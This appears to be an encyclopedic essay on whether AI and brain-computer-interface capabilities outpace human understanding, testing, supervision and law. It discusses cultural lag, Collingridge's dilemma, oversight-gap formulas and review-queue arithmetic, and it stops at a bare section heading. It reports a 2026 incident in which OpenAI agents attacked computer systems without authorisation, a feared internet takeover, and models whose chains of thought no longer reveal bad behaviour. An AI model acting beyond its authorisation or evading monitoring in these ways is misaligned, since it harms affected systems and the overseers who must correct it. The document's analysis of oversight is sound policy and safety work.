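# Capability development outpacing human control and understanding in AI and neurotechnology

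## The claim and the ideas it rests on

The claim is that the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) and neurotechnology are growing faster than people's ability to explain, test, supervise and regulate them. Neurotechnology means the devices and methods that record, interpret or alter the activity of the nervous system. Capability means what a system can do under good conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Those who accept the claim often also conclude that somebody should govern the speed of development itself, because safeguards may otherwise come too late.

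Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim most bluntly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI could, if unchecked, "outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, focuses instead on what it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly but evidence of its effects arrives slowly, so legislators may lock in a useless rule if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait.

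The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, argued in the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026) that systems joining AI to brain devices could infer a person's mental states and shape their thinking through continuous feedback. The group said that rules covering only personal data do not address these risks, but cautioned that many of these capabilities remain unevenly developed. Brogan (2025) reports in *Scientists on 'urgent' quest to explain consciousness as AI gathers pace* that three consciousness researchers, Axel Cleeremans, Liad Mudrik and Anil Seth, warn that AI and neurotechnology are advancing faster than the science of consciousness, so people might create a conscious system by accident. This gap is narrower than the one Amodei describes, and it would remain even if engineers could control every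 AI system perfectly.

### How developers build what they cannot explain

An ordinary program behaves as it does because a person wrote that behaviour into it. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (Amodei, 2025) gives the example of a food delivery app that lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that feature. Programmers don't write the behaviour of today's AI models in this way.

A neural network is in effect a very large arithmetic formula. Numbers standing for words, pixels or sounds go in, pass through layers of simple units loosely modelled on brain cells, and come out as other numbers. Every connection between units has a weight, an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next, and a large model has billions or trillions of weights. Before training, the weights are close to random and the output is gibberish.

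Training changes the weights. For a language model, the software takes a stretch of real text and hides the next word. The network assigns a probability to every word that might come next, and the software measures how badly it did. The usual measure is the loss, $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the word that really followed. A network that gave the right word a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.3; at 90% the loss is about 0.1. The software then works out, for each weight $w$, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges the weight the helpful way:

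$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The process then repeats with the next stretch of text. This first stage, pre-training, runs through billions or trillions of examples and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to Bengio and colleagues. In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model further on selected examples of good answers, or score its outputs and adjust the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

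People can train a network without knowing how it gets from input to answer, because the procedure needs only a score and a direction of improvement. They choose the network's layout, the data, the score and the amount of computation, and repeated adjustment produces the rest. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener picks the species and supplies water, light and a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, similarly writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that AI is "grown more than designed" and that the largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

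Two difficulties follow. A trained network consists of numbers, and because it spreads what it has learned across many units, researchers often cannot isolate the part responsible for a given behaviour. The score is also only a stand-in for what the developers want. Predicting the next word only partly overlaps with giving a person honest, useful help, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Developers who find bad behaviour in a network usually have to train it further, because they cannot look for a faulty line of code as they would in an ordinary program.

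### Compute, benchmarks and agents

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training or running a model, or the hardware that performs them. Pachocki attributes progress chiefly to compute, and treats new algorithms largely as "discoveries along the path of scaling". If that is right, a company can make its models more capable by buying more chips, even if nobody's understanding of those models keeps pace. More compute can also help after training. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and allowing them more steps often improves results on hard problems.

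Developers measure what a model can do with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The tasks might be answering graduate-level science questions or fixing real software bugs. Benchmarks allow comparison between models and over time. A high score can be misleading because the questions may have been in the training data, or the format may allow a shortcut. Once most models score near the top, the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing them.

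An agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. A chatbot asked why a program crashes produces an explanation, which has no effect until a person acts on it. An agent given the same problem produces a command, perhaps to open a file. Surrounding software runs the command and returns the result to the model, which produces the next command, and this repeats until the program works or someone stops it. A wrong command can therefore run before anyone has checked it.

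### What a brain-computer interface is

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns brain signals into commands for a machine or, under some definitions, sends signals into the brain. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, counts only devices that turn brain signals into commands. The BCI Society's definition, which *Brain–Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Rehabilitation* reproduces, also allows for devices that stimulate the brain.

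A paralysed person who wants to move a cursor imagines moving a hand. Brain cells communicate by small electrical discharges, which electrodes (conducting contacts) pick up as a changing voltage. Electronics amplify the signal and convert it into numbers. Software called a decoder estimates the intended movement from those numbers and moves the cursor to match. The person sees where the cursor went and adjusts.

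The quality of the signal and the harm to the body depend largely on where the electrodes sit. A cap or headband needs no surgery, but fluid, skull and scalp weaken the signal before it reaches the electrodes. An array that penetrates the brain can distinguish single neurons at intervals of less than a millisecond, but it injures tissue and covers only a small area, according to *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding*. Electrodes laid on the brain's surface, under the skull, are a compromise between the two. Another type of implant is inserted through a vein in the neck.

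Penetrating electrodes also have a mechanical problem, which *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes. Metal is around a million times stiffer than brain tissue, and as the brain shifts slightly against it, the rubbing causes inflammation and scarring that degrade the signal. Partly for this reason, newer decoders are often trained networks that can adapt as the signal drifts, whereas older ones applied fixed rules to a few chosen features of the signal. Each decoder needs calibration to its user, and some add a language model that predicts the intended words. So in a modern BCI, people may have designed neither the brain nor the detailed workings of the network connected to it.

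### Understanding, testing, supervision and rules

At least four things can fall behind as capabilities grow. Understanding is being able to explain why a system produced an output and predict what it will do in a new situation. Testing means finding out by trial what a system can do and how it behaves, ideally before the public can use it. Supervision means that a person or another machine watches the system while it runs and can correct or stop it. Rules are the laws, standards and company policies that determine who must do these things and what happens if they don't.

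Understanding, control and supervision can exist without one another. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, relying on long experience instead of an explanation. A reviewer may have full authority to stop an AI agent but be unable to read code as fast as the agent writes it. With implants, supervision can fail for lack of money. GAO found that some people in clinical trials lost their devices afterwards because nobody funded further medical support.

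*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) uses "oversight" to mean both understanding and informed control, and calls the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved the "oversight gap". Whether understanding is essential is disputed. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* quotes Sayash Kapoor, an AI safety researcher, as saying that explaining a model's inner workings is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safe behaviour, since filters, checks and good design also make models safe. Amodei's reply, in effect, is that outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether a model is deceptive, just as asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one may teach an investigator something but hardly settles the question.

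### The chess engine

Superior capability alone is not enough to cause alarm. Chess engines far outplay people and are only partly understood, but they pose no problem of control. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and today a program on an ordinary phone can beat any human player. The strongest engines evaluate positions with trained neural networks, so even their programmers cannot fully explain why one position scores above another.

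The reason is that a chess engine only produces moves on a board, and it is easy to test because winning games is exactly what its makers want and anyone can count the wins. Switching it off also does no harm, and the worst result of a blunder is a lost game. Bengio and colleagues class chess programs as narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task or a few very similar ones.

Most of these reassurances do not apply to a general-purpose agent. It can do more tasks than testers can cover, it runs commands on real computers, and a business that depends on it cannot switch it off without loss. Pachocki writes that AI "just needs to surpass enough" human capabilities to be very useful or very dangerous.

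Conversely, a fault in a BCI matters a great deal even if the device isn't superhuman. A person typing through an implant may be slower than a practised typist, but the hardware is inside their head. In both cases, how much a fault matters depends on what the system can affect and how quickly people can notice and undo a mistake.

### The argument

The case for governing the pace of development has four premises.

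1. Capability is growing fast, and its growth may accelerate.
2. Understanding, testing and supervision grow more slowly.
3. Rules grow more slowly still.
4. The shortfall can cause serious harm before anyone corrects it.

Conclusion: the pace itself should be governed, along with the finished products.

Each premise has critics. On the first, Amodei dates a drastic acceleration to about the summer of 2026, and Pachocki expects the current pace to continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then improves AI further. Chan and colleagues note, however, that shortages of compute and the difficulty of fitting AI into real work could dampen any speed-up. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends before December 2025, thought a plateau, steady growth and a dramatic acceleration were all plausible before 2030. The premise also groups AI models, which improve from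 month to month, with brain implants, which improve over years.

On the second, Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' chains of thought to catch bad behaviour. Chan and colleagues list reasons why AI might weaken oversight and reasons why it might strengthen it. Automated researchers could produce more code and experiments than people can review, and their results could be harder to follow. But these systems also leave extensive logs, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way no employee would accept.

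Legal scholars call the third premise the pacing problem. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably within months, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. But contract, tort and criminal law already apply to AI companies, although how well they fit is uncertain. For medical implants, regulation partly comes first, since US regulators must authorise a device before a company can sell it.

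Amodei's evidence for the fourth idea is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He grants that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Someone less worried could read the incident as a failure that people caught in time. Part of the disagreement is about what can be undone. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and removing an implant requires another operation.

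Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also requires that slowing down is possible and that people would use the time well. Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that today's models have changed this. Slowing down also has drawbacks, such as delaying medical and scientific benefits. Pachocki favours voluntary slowdowns, but he thinks the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to protect computer systems against other AI.

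## The pacing problem in law and technology studies

The worry that rules change more slowly than the things they govern is at least a century old. In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called this delay "cultural lag". He separated a society's material culture, such as its factories and machines, from its adaptive culture, the customs, laws and institutions people use to adjust to it. In modern times the material culture usually changes first, and until the adaptive culture catches up, people live under customs, laws and institutions suited to earlier conditions.

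Ogburn's main test case was industrial accidents. Work with hand tools had injured few people, but by 1913, according to one estimate, American industry had about 25,000 fatal accidents a year and another 700,000 that disabled someone for four weeks or longer. An injured worker's main remedy was to sue the employer. Germany had introduced a better remedy in 1884, a compensation scheme that paid according to the injury, but most American states adopted such schemes only in the 1910s. Ogburn attributed the delay partly to state legislatures that met every two years for short sessions, and partly to workers, who needed the change, being only one of the classes that had to agree to it.

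He also saw that a lag is hard to measure because people must judge when the old rule stopped being good enough, though the lag's end can often be dated from a statute. Estimates of the lag between a new capability in AI or neurotechnology and adequate oversight of it have the same problem, because people disagree about what is adequate.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, asked when anyone could control a technology at all. The "dilemma of control" in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) has two horns:

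1. Early in a technology's life, nobody can predict its social consequences, so nobody knows what to control.
2. By the time people discover the harmful consequences, the technology is so much a part of the economy and of daily life that changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.

The first part of the dilemma is a lack of knowledge, and the second is a lack of power. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article that tests the dilemma against later experience, explains why each arises. A new technology is still changing, and its effects appear only once people use it on a large scale. By then, businesses and users have a stake in keeping it as it is.

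Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, wrote on the blog Technology Liberation Front in 2018 that the dilemma is in a sense "simply a restatement of the pacing problem". The two are different, and a little notation makes the difference plain. Let $K$ be the date by which people know enough about a technology's harms to choose a rule, $E$ the date after which the technology is too entrenched to change at a reasonable cost, and $D$ the time lawmakers need to pass a rule and put it into effect. Lawmakers who wait for the knowledge will be in time only if

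$$K + D < E$$

The pacing problem is that law takes too long to respond to a new technology, whereas Collingridge's dilemma is that a technology's effects become known only after it is entrenched. A legislature that could pass a statute overnight would eliminate the delay but still fail, because in the technology's early years it would not know what to write.

The inequality also shows that faster lawmaking is only one of three remedies. Researchers can bring $K$ forward by learning about harms sooner, and engineers can push $E$ back by keeping a technology easy to change. Collingridge mainly favored the last remedy. He wanted people to introduce technologies in small steps and to prefer designs they could correct cheaply. Thierer reads the dilemma as an implicit call for pre-emptive control, which is a different policy. Such misreadings may be common. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge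 and the dilemma of control*, found a mismatch between how often researchers cite Collingridge and how deeply they engage with his work.

Outcomes have been better than the dilemma suggests, even for civil nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as its strongest example. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power among the successes. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the only large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, has a projected death toll of zero. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, projected deaths from radiation also round to zero, although the evacuation led to about fifty deaths. Chernobyl, where operators recklessly ran a reactor of dangerous design, was far worse, with roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected deaths from cancer.

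Rules and safeguards kept up with reactors because there were few plants, technically competent organisations ran them, engineers could build in several layers of backup, and almost everyone dreaded an accident enough to accept strict control. According to the same article, risks are harder to manage when their causes are new, when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology is "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose AI fits that last description well. Brain implants are more like reactors, since few companies make them and surgeons have long understood the risks of infection and bleeding. The risk that an employer might one day draw inferences from a worker's neural data is less familiar.

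### Why law slows down

"There has always been a pacing problem," the bioethicist Wendell Wallach is quoted as saying in Thierer's essay for The Bridge (2018), but he was concerned that change has sped up. The fullest account of the legal side is in the book *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In it, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives two reasons why law falls behind.

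Legislators often write laws as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 the US Congress set graduated requirements for states with polluted air and tied them to the ozone limit then in force, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour. But the statute also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the requirements for states no longer made sense, and a long round of litigation began.

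The other is that the institutions have become slower. Legislators have time for only a few subjects, tend to act after a crisis, and may not return to a statute for decades. Agencies must produce more and more analysis before they issue a rule, partly so that it will survive a court challenge, a trend legal scholars call ossification. Courts follow precedent, and lawsuits take years. In 2001 the appeals court in the Microsoft antitrust case noted that it was judging conduct from six years earlier, which it called an eternity in the computer industry.

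Marchant's evidence for a widening gap is weaker than his account of the causes. For technology, he offers growth curves, such as that of GenBank, a public database of DNA sequences that grew from 606 entries in 1982 to more than 108 million in 2009. For law, he offers case histories and a long list of experts who say that law is behind. The growth of a DNA database does not show how much new law genetics needs. His evidence documents real failures and a widely shared worry, but it does not measure the gap between technology and law.

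Marchant sees two basic remedies, slowing the science or making the law better at adapting. He thinks the first is highly unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value. Amodei and others who want to govern the pace of AI development are reviving that first option.

Marchant's suggestions for the second remedy include scheduled reviews and sunset clauses, which make a statute expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. California tried reviews with its 1990 rule requiring carmakers to sell zero-emission vehicles. Regulators re-examined the rule every two years and could adjust it to what carmakers were able to build, but the reviews also brought repeated delays and gave companies a reason to manoeuvre.

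Marchant has put most weight on soft law, meaning measures that create real expectations but that no court directly enforces, such as guidelines, codes of conduct and private technical standards. An organisation can write these in months and drop them if they fail. As an example of soft law that works, Marchant cites stem-cell research, where leading journals accept papers only from scientists who follow agreed standards. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021) reports that he and a colleague, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, compiled 634 soft-law programmes for AI. About two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. Some of those programmes may work anyway, but outsiders have little way to tell which.

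Soft law can also become binding in practice. Courts may treat an established industry principle as the standard a careful company should have met, and insurers may refuse to cover companies that ignore it. Marchant admits that AI is a difficult case, because many of the guidelines would cost companies money. Researchers who want to publish in a top journal have a strong reason to follow its rules, but a company that profits from manipulating its users has a strong reason to continue. Soft law shortens only $D$, because people drafting a voluntary code know no more about future harms than people drafting a statute.

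### The evidence dilemma

With AI, policymakers again face a choice between acting too early and acting too late, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. The first edition of their report, in January 2025, already used the term and warned that waiting for stronger evidence could make some risks impossible to mitigate if capabilities jumped suddenly.

In Collingridge's account the technology becomes entrenched, but in the AI version a bad early rule can too. Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, gives an American example. The Audio Home Recording Act set up royalties on digital audio recorders and the media they used, so that copyright owners would get paid for perfect copies. Congress had acted early and guessed wrong about which machines people would use. People did most of their copying on ordinary computers and hard drives, and the scheme became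 almost irrelevant.

The two dilemmas also differ in the source of the ignorance. With AI, some of it is scientific. Bengio and colleagues note that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. But they also point out that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. Lawmakers can address that now, because a duty to disclose test results or report accidents doesn't require anyone to predict which harm will come. Such a duty also brings $K$ forward.

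### Whether law and technology are in a race

All these accounts assume that law can be ahead or behind. *Cultural Lag*, an encyclopedia entry on Ogburn's idea, argues, however, that parts of a culture can change at different rates and fit together badly without one lagging behind another. The term "lag" assumes that progress has a direction and treats the faster part as the standard.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, has developed this objection most carefully. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she argues that the image of a race treats law and technology as two objects, each at some measurable stage of progress. In practice, a new device lets people do something they could not do before, which can cause four problems: people may want a special law to restrict or encourage the new conduct; they may be unsure how an old rule applies to it; an old rule may cover too much or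 too little; or the reason for an old rule may have disappeared. In *Does Technology Require New Law?*, Friedman (2001) adds that technology can make a rule easier or harder to break or enforce, and that a legal system may leave its rules unchanged.

Most inventions cause none of these problems. As Bennett Moses points out, killing someone with a new device is still murder, and the existing rules of the road apply to the latest car. Negligence, fraud and consumer protection law also apply to a new product from the day it appears. When it is unclear how existing law applies, judges reason by analogy. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract accepted by telex, a machine for sending typed messages over a wire, took effect. A telex message was written, like a letter, but arrived instantly, like a telephone call. The court applied the rule for telephone calls, so no new legislation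 was needed.

Delay can be useful on this view, because a court that waits for a real dispute sees how people use the technology. Even Marchant grants that early rules for nanotechnology would probably have been premature. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes much further and argues that lawmakers should rarely write special statutes for AI. He says that they lack the knowledge to do it well and that large technology companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Dickinson accepts that rule-making has ossified but, unlike Marchant, concludes that if agencies struggle to update narrow rules, legislators should write fewer of them and rely on broad principles that don't need updating.

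Thierer regards the gap as partly welcome. In a later book from the Mercatus Center, he writes that he leans towards the optimists because new tools have repeatedly improved human life, though he grants that the pessimists have some legitimate concerns. He expects societies to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before. That is reasonable for technologies whose mistakes people can survive and correct, but past recoveries are poor evidence about a mistake that leaves no chance to recover.

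A related weakness of general law is that it mostly works after the harm has happened. A negligence claim needs an injured person, proof of who caused the injury and a defendant who can pay. The prospect of a lawsuit makes companies more careful beforehand, and a judge can sometimes order them to stop. But a company that could cause more damage than it could pay for has too little to fear from a claim for damages.

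Ogburn's account of factory accidents shows that rules can fail to keep up with technology even when the harms are ordinary and general law already applies. Injured workers could sue from the start, but in Ohio the average delay was more than a year, and legal costs took between 10 and 50 per cent of the sums awarded. The compensation schemes that followed paid almost automatically, and because employers now bore more of the cost of accidents, they had a reason to prevent them. In one group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917, although Ogburn noted that the new laws were not the only cause.

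Regulators allowed millions of dirty cars onto the road and cleaned up the exhaust afterwards. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts this kind of catching up as a success only if the environment suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. Dickinson's argument is therefore strongest for harms such as fraud, where a court can order repayment, and weakest for a lethal accident or the release of dangerous model weights. The usual legal tool for irreversible harms is a licence or a compulsory test before use, as with reactors and implants. Judges decide one dispute at a time and cannot build such a system, so a legislature has to act before the harm occurs.

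## How a delay in oversight becomes a loss of control

Researchers have defined the distance between capability and oversight in several ways. Chan and colleagues define an "oversight gap" as the oversight needed, which they call "oversight demand", minus the oversight achieved. Oversight demand rises when AI systems make more errors, produce more work per day or take part in higher-stakes decisions, and it falls when the systems become more reliable.

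They also distinguish achieved oversight from oversight capacity, meaning the expertise, labour and monitoring tools that an organisation could put to use. Let $N$ be the oversight needed, $P$ the oversight possible with the present staff and tools, and $A$ the oversight achieved. The oversight gap is then

$$N - A = (N - P) + (P - A)$$

Here $N - P$ is missing capacity and $P - A$ is unused capacity. A company with too few reviewers can hire more or buy better tools. Hiring doesn't help a company that already has a good security team but releases its software without waiting for the team's verdict.

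Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as reasons why capacity goes unused. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, add a commercial motive. In their model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. A company that deploys unchecked work collects the gains, but much of the risk falls on others, so skipping the check can be profitable. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a single worker who is short of time. Doing the job by hand takes too long and careful checking also takes time, so a worker who is bad at checking may hand the job to the AI and check nothing. Both papers are theoretical and explain why capacity might go unused, but they don't measure how much does.

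### Capability minus control

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the gap as a formula:

$$G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$$

$C_{\text{AI}}$ stands for what AI systems can do at time $t$ that has real consequences. $C_{\text{control}}$ stands for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, restrict and interrupt those systems.

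Capability and control have no common unit, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Capability might be measured by the length of the tasks a model can finish, and control by the number of decisions a company's staff can review in a day.

Converting capability and control into index points doesn't settle whether the gap between them is growing, because somebody has to choose the size of a point, and that choice can reverse the answer. Suppose a capability index rises from 40 to 80 in a year while a control index rises from 50 to 70. The gap, capability minus control, rises from −10 to 10. If the designers of the control index had made each point half as large, the same improvement would have run from 100 to 140, and the gap would have stayed at −60. If they had made each point a third of the size, the gap would have fallen from −110 to −130.

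Sienicki and Sienicki concede that no agreed scale exists and treat the formula as conceptual shorthand. They also warn that a widening gap does not prove that control is inadequate or that a catastrophe will follow. Safeguards may have started with a wide margin, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. A single total can also obscure the failure of one safeguard if there are improvements elsewhere.

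A gap makes more sense when it compares amounts of the same thing. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026), which deals with AI agents that carry out financial transactions, converts an agent's authority into the amount of verification it requires. It then subtracts the verification available, and counts the gap as zero if more is available than required. Chan and colleagues likewise subtract one amount of oversight from another. This avoids mismatched units, but somebody must still judge how much oversight a given system needs. Chan and colleagues avoid that judgement by considering only changes in demand, since people disagree about how much money and productivity to give up for safety.

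### A lag measured in time

The lag is the time between the arrival of a capability and the arrival of oversight adequate to it, so people can measure it without agreeing on a scale for capability. If they complete an adequate check of a model a year after it appeared, the lag is 12 months. People can still disagree about what is adequate, as Ogburn found with factory laws, so they need to settle on a standard before they measure the lag.

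*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI that controls robots, proposes timing two parts of the delay in oversight, how long reports take to arrive and how long institutions take to respond to them. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) want AI companies to publish two durations for every new generation of models. The first is the time from the start of training until the model is ready for release, and the second is the time an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it fixed beforehand. An adequate review could take longer than training, so Rosenbacke and colleagues treat the comparison as a warning sign and set no threshold. They worry more about "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on the next generation before anyone has resolved the important doubts about the last one.

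When capability grows exponentially, a lag in months implies a lag in capability. Suppose some measured capability $C$ doubles every $d$ months, starting from $C_0$:

$$C(t) = C_0 \, 2^{t/d}$$

With a lag of $L$ months, the newest system that people have adequately checked dates from time $t - L$. The current system exceeds it by a factor of

$$\frac{C(t)}{C(t-L)} = \frac{C_0 \, 2^{t/d}}{C_0 \, 2^{(t-L)/d}} = 2^{L/d}$$

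The starting level of capability cancels out, so only the lag in oversight and the doubling time of capability matter. A common measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated early on that the time horizon was doubling every 7 months. The latest estimate, in METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is about 3.6 months.

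| Lag | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

At the slower rate, after a 12-month lag, the current model could handle tasks 3.3 times as long as those the last checked model could handle. With the faster doubling, overseers would have to cut the lag to about 6 months to keep that factor at 3.3. A lag matters much less when a technology improves slowly. If some measure of a brain implant's performance doubled every five years, a 12-month lag would put the current device only 15% ahead of the last one checked.

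Even a constant lag in oversight produces a widening gap in capability. Suppose the length of the tasks AI models can finish doubles every 6 months, and oversight runs 12 months behind. If the current model can finish four-hour tasks, the last one checked could finish one-hour tasks, a gap of three hours. A year later, the current model can finish 16-hour tasks and the last one checked could finish four-hour tasks. The gap has quadrupled to 12 hours, although the lag is still a year and the ratio between the task lengths is still four.

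These factors measure growth in the length of tasks a model can finish, and danger does not necessarily grow in proportion. A model that finishes tasks ten times as long may cross no threshold that matters, whereas a model with 1.8 times the time horizon of its predecessor may be the first that can complete a break-in to a computer network. Old safeguards may also still work on a new model. For example, an agent with permission only to read a database cannot edit the records directly, however capable it becomes. A company can also always postpone a release until the check is complete, which keeps unchecked models from the public whatever the doubling time.

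### The review queue

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents' work. If a company's reviewers can check 1,000 software changes a day and its agents produce 800, the reviewers can keep up. But if the agents' output doubles every four months, it passes 1,000 within six weeks. After a year, the agents produce 6,400 changes a day, and 5,400 of them (84%) go unreviewed.

If review capacity doubles every six months, reviewers can check 4,000 changes a day by the end of the year, and 37.5% of changes go unreviewed. If it doubles every four months, they can check 8,000 a day, which covers every change. Doubling the number of reviewers once, at the start, postpones the overload by only four months.

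*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) contains a more abstract version of this result. In its model, AI does the research that improves AI, capability growth becomes runaway, and a fixed share of the AI labour goes to research on oversight. Changing that share affects the timing but, except in a borderline case, not whether oversight eventually becomes negligible relative to capability. That depends on how strongly each kind of research responds to extra labour and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The problem of units returns here, because the model has to assume that the ratio of oversight to capability is meaningful. The queue avoids this problem because the agents' output and the reviewers' capacity are both measured in changes per day.

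The company could hold back every change until someone has reviewed it. But with its original reviewers, about 620,000 changes would be waiting by the end of the year, or some 20 months' work. Managers would be under heavy pressure to release them without review.

Human review may not be able to grow fast enough. According to *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), checking effort grows at least in proportion to the agents' output unless people trust the agents more and check a smaller fraction. Learning how far to trust them takes experience, and the experience required also grows with the amount of work. Catalini and colleagues argue that when companies automate junior jobs, they remove the practice through which people become expert reviewers.

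But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a company can use automated checks and limited permissions to reserve human review for the decisions with the greatest potential impact. If nine-tenths of the 6,400 daily changes could not damage anything important, 640 would remain, and the original reviewers could check them all. Sorting the changes correctly is the hard part, because a dangerous change classified as harmless gets no human review.

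### When a gap does harm

The fourth premise of the argument for governing the pace was that a shortfall in oversight can cause serious harm before anyone corrects it. Let $T_H$ be the time from a fault to serious harm, $T_D$ the time people take to detect the fault, and $T_R$ the time they take to respond. They prevent the harm if

$$T_D + T_R < T_H$$

Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly define control as people's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and stop or limit the action while doing so can still change the outcome. Once detecting and responding to a fault takes longer than the fault takes to cause harm, people no longer have control over that fault, even if the off switch works perfectly.

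Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, made the classic case for worrying about this delay in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He thought people might react too late to a fast machine, just as a driver who sees a wall may hit it before the car can stop. He granted that people might come to understand any machine they built, but possibly long after it had finished its task. His example of a machine escaping its maker's full control was a draughts program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training.

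A draughts program harms nobody, so the example shows only that machines can surprise their makers. Wiener also warned that people with the power to stop a machine may lack the information that would justify using it: "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". Similarly, a patient with ataxia may have sound muscles but still fall over because they get no information about their body's position. In the OpenAI incident of 2026, engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until July.

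In Wiener's other example, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, learns too late that production should have stopped six months earlier, and goes bankrupt from the unsaleable stock. The harm builds up slowly, over months, but $T_D$ is even longer.

People can shorten $T_R$ by deciding in advance how to respond. Stock exchanges halt trading automatically once prices have moved by a preset amount, so nobody has to decide in a panic. An automatic stop can act as fast as the system it governs, but it responds only to what its designers thought to measure, so it doesn't shorten $T_D$ for a fault nobody foresaw.

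Companies could measure detection times. Chan and colleagues propose that they record, for samples of AI-generated work, which pieces had defects, how serious the defects were and how long each went unnoticed. Such a record would test the fourth premise more directly than any capability score. However, it would omit defects that nobody has found, and existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors.

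How much a missed deadline costs depends on whether people can undo the harm. If a fault does damage at a steady rate $r$, the total for reversible harm is roughly

$$r \, (T_D + T_R) + \text{cost of repair}$$

When harm is reversible, a slow response leaves more damage to repair, but people can still repair it and learn from the mistake. If the harm is irreversible, a check that comes afterwards can only help prevent the next case. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that emergency off switches and rollbacks, which restore a system to an earlier state, may fail when an agent's actions are consequential and irreversible. For example, restoring yesterday's version of a program does not retrieve confidential files that an agent has sent to a stranger. Similarly, a clinician who notices a bad stimulation setting on an implant can change it quickly, but cannot remove scar tissue that has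 already formed around the electrodes.

Delay can also make reversible harm harder to reverse. A reviewer who finds a faulty software change on the day it appears can remove it. Three months later, thousands of other changes may depend on it, and removing it would mean redoing them. This is a small-scale case of the entrenchment Collingridge described, and it happens sooner when agents build on unreviewed work faster.

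The fourth premise is therefore true of only some systems. Oversight of an agent that drafts text for a person to read can lag by a year with little damage. An agent that can send money, delete backups or copy itself to other computers may do permanent damage in minutes. A company can require human approval before any such action. But each approval takes time and adds to the reviewers' queue, and *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the burden of such oversight can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works on its own.

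## How fast AI capability is growing and spreading

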